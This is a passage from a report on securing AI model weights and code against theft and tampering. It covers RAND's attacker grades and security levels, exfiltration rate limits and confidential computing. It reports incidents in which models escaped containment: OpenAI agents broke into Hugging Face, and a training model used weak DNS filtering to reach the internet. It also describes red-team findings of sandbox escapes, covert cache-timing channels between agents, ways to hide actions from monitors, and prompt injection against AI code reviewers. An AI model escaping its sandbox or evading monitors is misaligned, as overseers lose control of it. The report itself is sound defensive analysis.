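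### How RAND compiled the attacks

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Of the other 14, two specialized in insider threats and the rest came from government national security work and the security industry. The company staff knew how the systems worked, but they would also have to work under any measures they recommended.

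The team used published work and the interviews to list ways to steal weights, then looked for a real case of each. It kept the attacks for which it found a case, some that most of the experts who commented thought new but likely, and a few that several experts said states had used without leaving public evidence. The final list has 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

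The experts then estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed with each vector, and some of them debated the estimates in workshops. RAND used roughly the middle of their answers and overruled anyone who called an attack impossible when it had already happened. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so some scores may reflect the judgement of only a few people.

### Five grades of attacker

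RAND calls its grades of attacker operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers; skilled groups making a low-priority attempt |
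| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states most want to succeed |

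RAND groups angry employees with criminal gangs at OC3 because defending against either takes about the same resources, even though the employees rely on access and the gangs on skill.

The next table gives one example from each of the nine categories, with RAND's score for a single attacker's chance of success against a single company. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security.

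| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Using a password or key that someone left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a bug in the login system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less protected copy of the weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
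| AI-specific attacks | Sending a prompt that makes the model's server run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Inferring data from a machine's radio emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access | Planting a malicious portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Tampering with code the company builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

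Of the 38 attack vectors, an amateur has a better than 60% chance of succeeding with none, a lone professional with two, a criminal gang with 13, an ordinary state operation with 18 and a top-priority state operation with 29. Nine vectors score 1 for every attacker below OC4 and higher for at least one grade of state attacker, though the number in RAND's text is eight. These nine include armed break-ins and military takeover as well as quieter methods.

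RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, so these percentages are not the chances of stealing a model. A theft usually takes several steps. A thief who needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, will complete all three only about a third of the time.

The grades also assume that capability comes from people, time and money. AI agents can now replace some of each, so $10,000 probably buys a more capable attack than it did in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal for a national programme, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. Hacktron's three researchers exploited a fault in OpenAI's login system about two days after they started examining its forum. RAND had given a criminal group only a 20% to 40% chance of exploiting a bug of that kind. One success does not refute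 that estimate, especially as Hacktron had spent months looking for flaws at several companies.

### What each security level adds

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, should stop the category of attacker with the same number, and each includes everything in the levels below it. RAND describes the levels as benchmarks to adapt, not as a complete standard.

SL1 is ordinary good practice. The company installs updates, requires two-factor authentication, buys reputable security products and gives employees only the access they need. RAND thought this would be enough against only the most trivial attackers.

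At SL2, a company stores weights only on servers, encrypts them, logs every sensitive use and pays outsiders to test its defences. These measures should stop most professionals looking for an easy target. They do not cover insiders, who RAND says are one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

RAND designed SL3 assuming that the attacker already has some access or knowledge the company does not expect. Far fewer people can use the weights, and only through restricted software that makes copying difficult. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that one mistake is not enough to lose the model. It has to secure its whole supply chain, which RAND says includes the air conditioners.

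At SL4, the most important protections rely on hardware instead of software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted even while a processor is using them. The company needs four independent layers of protection and a security team with experience of intelligence agencies. These measures will noticeably slow researchers' work.

At SL5, the company keeps weights on a network with no outside connection, supervises everyone who goes near them, and protects them with eight independent layers of security. Even then, RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It thought the measures might take five years to develop and would probably require help from national security agencies.

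Weights in production use are exempt from network isolation, because a model on an isolated network cannot answer the public's questions. The copy that serves users is therefore the hardest to protect at the highest security level. RAND recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and output only the model's answers.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, and others called that limit unnecessary or impractical. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 is therefore less certain than a claim to have reached SL2, even if the company has implemented every listed measure.

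### An exposed key and a radio receiver

Two hypothetical attacks make the levels easier to compare. In the first, a criminal gang finds a Larkfield engineer's login token in an old file. In the second, a foreign intelligence service rents an office beside Larkfield's data centre and sets up a sensitive receiver.

At SL1, the engineer's token might be enough to steal the weights. The second proof of identity does not help if the engineer has already given it for that session, and somebody may have a copy of the weights on a laptop. At SL2, the gang has to find a token that opens the right server, and Larkfield's logs record what the gang does there. At SL3, even the right token only lets the gang use the model through the restricted software, as the engineer would. To copy the weights, the gang also has to defeat that software and evade the automated monitoring.

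Even if the gang managed that, an SL4 system would slow it down, because the hardware limits how quickly terabytes of data can leave. At SL5, the gang couldn't use the token from outside, because the system has no outside connection. The gang would need someone in the building, and that person would be supervised.

The intelligence service is attempting a side-channel attack. A processor's power use and faint radio emissions vary with the numbers it is handling, and someone who records them closely enough can sometimes work out those numbers. Collecting a whole model this way would be hopeless, but an encryption key is very short, and a service that had already copied Larkfield's encrypted weight files would need only the key to read them.

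Larkfield has almost no protection against this below SL4. At SL3 it searches its premises for unauthorised devices, but that won't find a receiver in the office next door. At SL4 it shields the machines against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on their emissions. At SL5 it also adds noise and delays to hide the signals, and makes the model take the same time over every calculation so that an attacker can't learn anything from the timing.

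The protections start at different levels because RAND generally put each one in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Exploiting exposed credentials scores 3 even for amateurs, so defences against it begin at SL1. Side-channel attacks first score above 1 at OC4, the attacker category matched to SL4.

Under this rule, an SL3 company may have no specific defence against an attack that a criminal gang would occasionally manage, because a score of 1 can mean a chance of almost one in five. If ten gangs each had a 10% chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. RAND warned that many attempts add up in this way, and this matters especially for the most attractive targets.

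### Source code and sabotage

RAND focused on weights and set aside the theft of source code, training data and model architecture, although it recognised that all three need protection. It chose weights because they combine the results of everything a developer spends on training, and because a company can confine them to a few machines. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report drawing on 21 experts, similarly calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they are far too large to memorise.

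A company could protect its weights at a high security level and still have an intruder read most of its code. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI is consistent with this, since by all accounts the weights were not in the monorepo. Many of RAND's general measures would also protect code. Its SL1 list includes giving employees only the access they need, and access to the monorepo seems to have been broader than that.

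RAND has since partly filled the gap with a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which sets out 44 ways to steal training methods and five security levels for protecting them. These levels supplement the ones for weights, and a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. Technical controls protect methods less well than weights, because an employee can give away a method in conversation. The experts in the study considered such human weaknesses highly exploitable by every grade of attacker, including amateurs.

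Both studies still largely omit sabotage. For example, RAND left poisoned training data off its 2024 list because poisoning is not a likely step in stealing weights.

In November 2026 Prime Intellect, which sells access to open models, disclosed that an intruder had tampered with a model it was serving. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that someone replaced the DeepSeek model that the company was serving with a publicly available version altered to remove refusals, which stayed in place from 8 to 10 November. The substitute did as well as the original on the two ability tests that Prime Intellect ran, so a customer who checked only the model's ability would not have noticed the change.

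The intruder did not need to steal weights, and the weights involved were public anyway. A company that used RAND's levels only to keep its model secret could have met all of them and still been vulnerable to the swap. Some of the measures would still help, such as SL3's frequent comparison of systems with a known good copy, which would probably have revealed the change if the comparison covered the weight files.

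### Where companies stand

In 2024 RAND listed several urgent priorities, such as giving fewer people access to weights, and said that leading companies had not fully implemented them. Most were feasible within about a year.

Later estimates of AI companies' security levels vary. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it has reached SL2 and guesses that OpenAI is slightly above that. xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated non-state attacker, which would put it at roughly SL3. The post calls this claim very implausible and notes that xAI gave no justification. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies higher, at about SL3, which is still too low to stop states.

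The higher figure in 2026 may reflect real improvement or a more lenient grader. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems, and companies have good reasons not to describe them in detail. Public incidents are only a rough check. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, but that case involved access to the model, not its weights. A company's level also depends on its least protected copy, so if a developer at SL3 keeps another copy with a host at SL2, its weights are protected only to SL2.

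In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team blamed the problem partly on incentives but thought it could be solved.

The SL5 Task Force is trying to make SL5, the highest level, achievable. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of its two leaders, described a group of around 40 people who wanted American AI developers to have the option of SL5 by about the middle of 2028. The task force now works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In May 2026 it published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the standard as designed for productivity and regular updating as well as security.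 A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the American government's standards agency, lists talks on this work and on a RAND standard for SL3.

RAND's view of what is possible has also changed since 2024. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) presents a design for running models that companies could build now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND's pessimism in 2024 concerned systems connected to the internet, so the two positions don't really conflict. The new design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but a public chatbot would still need a different approach.

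### The record of confirmed theft

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed and documented a theft of a model's weights. RAND had written in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The statements are compatible because, as far as is publicly known, people who had been given copies passed them on and nobody broke in.

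As of December 2026, no leading developer has confirmed that an intruder copied its weights, but intruders did reach some weights at Fireworks AI. Press accounts differ on which of two break-ins was involved. UNN links the unfinished models to the first, while the business site Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, link the weights to the second. The confusion probably arose because Fireworks covered both break-ins in one notice.

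It is not public whether anyone copied those weights or whose models they were. There is therefore still no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model through a break-in, but there is now a confirmed intrusion that reached weights of some kind.

The lack of a confirmed theft of a leading model is weak evidence that no state has stolen one. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and a state that stole a model would have every reason to keep it secret. Criminals are more likely to reveal a theft, because they usually want to sell what they have or extort money from the owner, as TeamPCP did with Mistral's code. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model.

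### What a stolen model is worth

People who want much stronger security make two different arguments. One is about national advantage. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies could not withstand a serious effort by Chinese intelligence. He conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights hardly mattered. He was worried about the weights of a future system with general human-level intelligence, and about the methods for building it, which he thought companies were already working out. On this view, a country could spend years building a lead and lose it in one theft. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes an even worse outcome, in which a state uses a stolen model for surveillance and military power and establishes a lasting totalitarian regime.

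The other argument is that theft lets people get around safeguards. Anthropic recently found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because it controls the systems Claude runs on. With a stolen copy, the same people could carry on without Anthropic seeing their questions.

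Sceptics see little reason for a company to slow its research for years to reach SL5, because much of what a thief would gain will soon be free to download legally. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

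The best reply is that the lag can be larger than average in the abilities that matter most. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of one such ability, finding security flaws. Defenders with early access can use even a four-month lead to repair their software, and a thief with the weights would take that lead away. Open developers can also decide not to release a dangerous model, or to remove some of its knowledge first, but nobody gets to make that choice when weights are stolen.

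A sceptic can accept all this and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. If an open model will have the same ability in four months, defenders have to be ready by then whether or not anyone steals a closed one. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a related point in a July 2026 letter, which argued that defenders need access to models as capable as the attackers'. The sceptic's argument is more convincing for hacking than for biological weapons, because repairing a flaw stops attacks that rely on it, but a country cannot prepare for a new disease in four months.

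Computing power also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, though less than sceptics sometimes suggest. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, running a thousand AI agents that each produce a million tokens a day would cost $5,000 a day. A thief without the developer's efficient software would pay more, and the largest models of 2026 may be more expensive to run. But even at ten times the price, a well-funded gang could afford to run the agents for a while. At RAND's rate, giving 100 million people 10,000 tokens each per day would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. Only a state or a very large company could do that, and it would also need enough processors.

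A stolen copy also stops improving on the day of the theft. If open models are four months behind, they may overtake it within a few months unless the thief knows how to develop it further. For a rival state, the training methods or lasting access to the developer's network could be worth more than one set of weights, which is close to what Aschenbrenner argued. For someone planning one attack, a few months with an unrestricted model might be enough.

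RAND did not take a side. It listed the availability of comparable models as one consideration in deciding how well to protect a particular model, which seems right. A developer has little reason to pay for SL4 if its model is no better than a free one. If it withholds a model because of what the model can do, that is also a reason to protect the model from theft.

That open models lag only briefly is much less reassuring for people who use Larkfield's deployed assistant. For an attacker who wants to practice attacks on it, a free model of similar ability is no substitute for an exact copy.

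## Controls that keep weights and code from being copied

Larkfield has to protect its model's weights, its code and its keys, and the same controls don't suit all three. Few people need to handle the weight files, but engineers copy code to their own machines every working day.

### Narrow access and short-lived keys

Least privilege means giving each person and program access only to what their work requires. It limits how much an intruder can open with one stolen login, but it does not keep the intruder out. The main drawback is the time it takes, because employees have to request access and somebody has to remove old permissions when they change projects. Permissions tend to pile up because hardly anyone complains about having too much access.

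Thiergart argued that the strict compartments of American government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" at AI companies. A company could instead restrict access to the few repositories that hold its best methods and its safety filters, and leave the rest open. The main difficulty is finding everything that needs to be restricted. Thiergart noted that a valuable method can be just a couple of lines of code, and such lines also turn up in test scripts and chat messages.

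MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes OpenAI's design for its research infrastructure, which includes least-privilege access for researchers, approval by several people for sensitive resources, and a separate service to hold credentials. Two years later, one employee's account still gave access to a lot of code, and some repositories held signing certificates. The design may have worked as described for research infrastructure, but it was a poor guide to security in the rest of the company.

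Companies can store keys in a separate credentials service. A program fetches the key it needs when it starts, so the code contains only the key's name, and a thief who copies the repository gets no usable keys. Companies also scan every proposed change for keys. The company has to replace any key that has ever been in the repository, because the history still contains it after the line is deleted.

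The service can also issue credentials that expire after an hour, for example. The keys that thieves collected through LiteLLM in March 2026 were still circulating in August, and hour-long keys would have been useless by then. Short-lived credentials help much less against malware that acts immediately. At TanStack, the attackers' code ran inside the release process and within minutes used its permission to publish. An intruder who gets the issuing service's signing key can make new credentials at will, as the agents at Hugging Face could. Every other system also comes to depend on the service, so when it fails, nothing can log in.

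### A second person's approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company handles requests to access its weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

The physical key defeats most phishing because its secret never leaves the device and it does not work on a fake login page. Malware on an employee's laptop can still act through a session the employee has opened, and the second approval is meant to guard against that. If an intruder had a 5% chance of controlling any one employee's session, and these chances were independent, the chance of controlling two particular employees' sessions would be 0.25%. In practice they are not independent, because a compromised tool that infects one engineer's machine may well be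 on a colleague's too.

Approval also fails when approvers get bored. Someone who gets forty reasonable requests a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. Making access to weights rare helps, because a request then looks unusual.

Companies use the same method for changes to code. For repositories that hold weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, names a team responsible for each critical part, and requires engineers to sign their changes cryptographically. A signature lets the repository reject a change from someone who has an engineer's password but not their signing key.

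Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, mainly in less sensitive files, so that reviews don't slow its engineers much. This is a sensible use of human attention, but it gives an intruder a new target, because a proposed change can include a comment addressed to the AI reviewer. Prompt injection results from Nasr's team suggest that a determined attacker would often find wording that works.

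### Delaying packages and tracing builds

A company can set its computers to block any package published in the last few days. This relies on outsiders finding malicious packages first, which they often do quickly. OpenAI was still introducing such a setting when the TanStack malware reached two of its machines.

Delaying updates also delays repairs. Attackers broke into OpenAI's user forum through a flaw for which a fix had been available for about a year, and they can now use AI tools to turn a published repair into an attack quickly. A reasonable rule is to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates but let somebody approve urgent repairs immediately. A company that follows this rule can still be exposed if a supplier doesn't release a repair promptly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the developers of Brotli,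 a widely used compression tool, corrected an error in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security flaw. They did not release a new version at the time, so companies that installed only official releases still had the flaw when OpenAI's testers found it.

An attacker can also write malware that stays dormant for longer than the delay. Waiting a week would expose it only if someone examined the package during that time.

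A company can issue provenance certificates, which are signed records of how a program was built, for its own software. Customers' computers can then be set to reject any program without one. Anthropic uses SLSA, a public framework for such records. Requiring certificates on customers' computers would have blocked Mistral's bad Python package, but not TanStack's packages, which had valid certificates.

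A stronger check is to build the same program on two separate machines and compare the digests. A poisoned cache on one machine would produce a mismatch. But engineers must first remove every harmless difference between builds, such as the timestamps many tools write into their output, and that can take months for a large product.

These build controls mainly prevent tampering. They also indirectly help prevent copying, because a thief can use a compromised build tool to steal keys.

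### Anthropic's measures of May 2025

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Most were practices that other careful companies already followed, such as allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software stop "less sophisticated malware". That limited claim is fair, because an approved code editor will run whatever its extensions contain, and thieves got into GitHub through a poisoned extension.

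The company also planted decoys that alert the security team when someone accesses them. Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of its staff.

Anthropic meant these measures to withstand criminal gangs, corporate spies, terrorists and states' untargeted attacks. It excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights, and states that specifically target the company. The approval rule still applies to those insiders and makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim that it would be enough to stop them.

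Anthropic also admitted that some exceptions to its controls remained and that it was working to reduce them. Every company of this size has exceptions, usually because an old system cannot meet a new rule. An intruder needs to find only one, so the number of exceptions, which Anthropic did not publish, may matter more than the number of controls.

### How long a theft takes

Anthropic had also begun to use a less common control, a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. It called this control preliminary and experimental, and did not say what rate it allowed.

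Limiting how fast data can leave the network makes a model slow to steal, because its weights are so large. All traffic from the machines that hold the weights passes through a few gateways, which count the data and slow or block anything above the limit. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it would take 8,000 seconds to copy. The table gives the times for this model, for a version compressed to a tenth of the size, and for a code store the size of the one thieves offered after the Mistral break-in.

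| What the thief copies | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| Squeezed model, 100 GB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Code store, 5 GB | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 11 hours |

A thief copying at the slowest rate would need about three months to take the full model but could take the code overnight. The company would have those three months to notice the theft of the model, and it may have replaced the model by the time the copy is complete.

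To make copying the code store take 93 days, the company would have to cut the outbound rate to 5 kilobits per second, which is slower than a 1990s telephone modem and too slow for any engineer to work with code. Outbound limits therefore protect weights far better than code, and they hardly protect secrets such as passwords, since even at that rate a single password would get through in a fraction of a second.

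The limit only delays the theft, so it is useful only if somebody notices the copying. RAND found that well-resourced groups often stay in a network for years, and such a group could wait 93 days. It could also copy more slowly than the limit allows to avoid triggering an alert. Anthropic reported that setting limits had already made unusual traffic easier to detect, because doing so forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems.

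Outgoing data is harder to limit on machines that serve the public, because they have to send out answers. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the service sends out 4 terabytes of text daily, four times the size of the model. A limit on total output high enough to allow that traffic would also allow an attacker to copy out the whole model.

A limit on each machine works much better. If 10,000 machines share the work equally, each sends about 400 megabytes a day. A cap of twice that amount leaves room for busy periods. A thief using the spare capacity would need almost seven years to copy the model from one machine, but only six hours with control of all 10,000. A company that relies on this kind of limit therefore also has to restrict lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from one server to others.

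A thief might also hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers without exceeding any limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explores recomputing answers on a separate machine to check that the model could have produced them. This takes extra computing, but a company could reduce it by checking only a sample of answers.

### Compression and partial copies

Companies already compress their models to make them cheaper to serve. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would cut the slowest theft from 93 days to 46, usually with some loss of quality. A thief can compress the model further than the company would, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run quickly while compressed. The thief only has to unpack it once and might accept a method that takes days. If that shrank the model tenfold, the slowest theft would take about nine days.

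The thief has to compress the weights on the victim's machines, where a large unexplained job might attract attention. If the company already keeps a compressed version, the thief can skip that step. A company should therefore base its transfer limit on the smallest version worth stealing. For copying a 100-gigabyte version to take 93 days, the limit has to be a tenth of a megabit per second.

Stopping a theft partway through helps, but an incomplete model may still be useful to the thief. Engineers sometimes shrink models by deleting whole layers, then recover much of the lost performance with further training. A thief with nine-tenths of the weights and some computing power could try the same method, while one with only a tenth would probably do better to start from a freely available model.

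A customer's adapter, the set of extra weights that goes with a public model, may be only a few hundred megabytes, so an attacker could copy it out in under an hour even at 1 megabit per second. Limits on outbound traffic at a host such as Fireworks would therefore protect a large private model fairly well but customers' adapters poorly.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects a weight file while it is stored or sent over a network. But a processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and an intruder with full control of the machine can usually read them from its memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data.

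To run its model on a hosting company's machines, Larkfield could encrypt the weights and keep the key. When the host's machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing the digest, a step called attestation. Larkfield's key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the digest matches the approved software. It sends the key only if both checks pass, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the processor.

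Under this arrangement, the host's staff can switch the machine off but cannot read the model, and a hacker who steals an administrator's password cannot read it either. If the hacker changes the serving program, its digest changes and the key service does not send the key. Confidential computing can therefore also prevent some tampering that Larkfield's other tests might miss.

Confidential computing cannot correct a mistake in the approved software. If a flaw makes the serving program print parts of its own memory, the processor will decrypt those parts as usual. Intruders may also target the key service, because whoever controls it can approve any software they like. Confidential computing also slows the system somewhat and takes a good deal of engineering work. Faults are harder to diagnose when engineers can't look into the machine's memory, which may be why some would rather not use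 it.

Academic researchers have repeatedly broken such protections since the late 2010s. Some attacks run on the target machine and infer secrets from timing or from traces left in the processor's internal memory. Chip makers have responded to many of these attacks with updates and, in some cases, new designs.

Other attacks need physical access. Researchers have placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. On several designs, the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, so patterns in the traffic revealed secrets. The most damaging attacks recovered the key that a chip uses to sign its attestation reports. With that key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass the attestation check, and Larkfield's service would send it the weights.

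A remote intruder cannot attach a device to a server's memory, so physical attacks matter less for the thefts covered in this report. They matter a lot if the host is dishonest or a state can get someone into the data centre. Chip makers often treat physical attacks as out of scope for their products. Larkfield could reasonably use confidential computing to protect against hackers and careless administrators, but it would be a mistake to hire a host it distrusted because it had that protection.

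Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. The experts were judging where more work would help, which suggests they did not think companies had finished this work.

### Sealed weight modules

The same experts ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. This would be special hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse, much like the device RAND recommended in 2024 to hold a model and release only its answers. Gekker and colleagues list the module as something to develop, and there is no public evidence that a leading developer serves a large model from one.

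Banks have used a small version of the idea for decades. A hardware security module stores cryptographic keys, uses them to sign or decrypt data, and never outputs them. Many of these devices erase themselves if someone opens the case. An outsider who takes over the computer connected to the module can use it to sign data, but only until the bank cuts off the connection.

A key is a few dozen bytes, however, while a large model is about a terabyte. A sealed module for a model would need many processors, fast links between them, a lot of power, and cooling. Its designers would have to secure every cable and pipe that enters the case. Some processors always fail in a large cluster, and a technician couldn't simply open the case to replace them.

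The main attraction is that the module only needs to send out text answers, so its outgoing connection can have very low bandwidth. In the example of 10,000 machines, each had to send only about 40 kilobits per second on average. A simple electronic part could enforce a limit near that rate without any software for an intruder to alter.

The company must also be able to load new models, and whoever controls that process can load a bad one. The weights also exist outside the module, on the machines that trained them and in backups. A thief could steal those copies instead, unless they were at least as well protected as the serving copy. An attacker can still query the sealed model, so the module would prevent white-box attacks that depend on a stolen serving copy but not ordinary jailbreaks.

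### What OpenAI changed from August to October 2026

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It did this to contain its own models, but some of the changes also make it harder for an outsider to steal weights, because an escaping model and a thief both need a path from the research machines to the internet.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's first changes. OpenAI had put code written by models into stronger isolation, separated the riskier work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that accounts hold even when they don't need them. A significant number of jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. The company estimated that monitoring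 its models used about 20% as much computing as running them.

The plan in OpenAI's incident report, published later in August, covers outbound traffic in more detail. Research machines may contact only approved destinations. Firewalls outside the machines enforce this limit, so a compromised machine cannot change it. The company also watches the approved connections for unusual volumes of data. Riskier jobs have one layer of network control around the job and another around the whole cluster.

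An incident at OpenAI on 20 September tested some of these controls. A model in training exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, to consult an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, causing confusion, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes.

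The model got only limited access, and nobody has suggested that any weights were copied out. But in two and a half hours, a thief with an open connection of 1 gigabit per second could have copied the whole terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, the thief would have copied about 1% of it. A company has more reason to limit the transfer rate if its emergency stop may fail.

OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" in which models train and browse saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The company also used teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of it.

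OpenAI, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing. They did find previously unknown flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the simulated computers that separate one job from another. They also found that isolated agents could signal to each other by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load.

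The clusters had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and logins, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws and tightened the limits. Logging services exist to send data elsewhere, though companies tend to treat such connections as routine. An outbound limit that covered user traffic but not logs would have had the same gap.

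These tests were demanding by ordinary standards, although Exame reports that researchers gave the agents code and hints. That help makes the findings more useful for repairs, but less so for estimating how quickly an uninformed intruder would succeed. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

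In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described network controls that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". The cluster keeps its cables and some connections for running the system. A true air gap, with no physical connection, would be much more expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said an air gap would require research teams at data centres around the world and doubted that the extra security would justify the cost. In 2025, Anthropic described outbound limits as a step that would help it prepare for an air gap if one became necessary.

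Against theft by outsiders, OpenAI's changes are most useful in the research clusters, which hold the new weights. They do less to protect the code that employees read on their laptops, and the machines that run ChatGPT must stay connected. OpenAI announced in November that it would test its defences further with Cathedral, the start-up that had got into Anthropic's business systems. Office systems are the right place to look next, because an intruder of that kind starts there.

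### Replacing keys and restoring a clean version

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. A playbook, which is a written plan for who does what, costs little compared with new hardware. A company that has one does not have to work out the order of steps while an intruder is still in its systems.

The order of work matters most when replacing secrets. Larkfield should first replace the keys that can create other keys, such as the one that signs login tokens, then the keys that can change what users receive, and finally those that can only read data. It has to do this from a machine it knows to be clean, or the intruder will read each new key as it appears. Each new key has to be working before the old one stops, unless Larkfield is willing to interrupt the service, as it should be for the most dangerous keys.

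Larkfield must then remove whatever the intruder changed, preferably by restoring a complete version of the system from before the break-in, including the code, weights, filters, standing instructions and outside packages. Restoring only the weights would not bring back a deleted dose warning.

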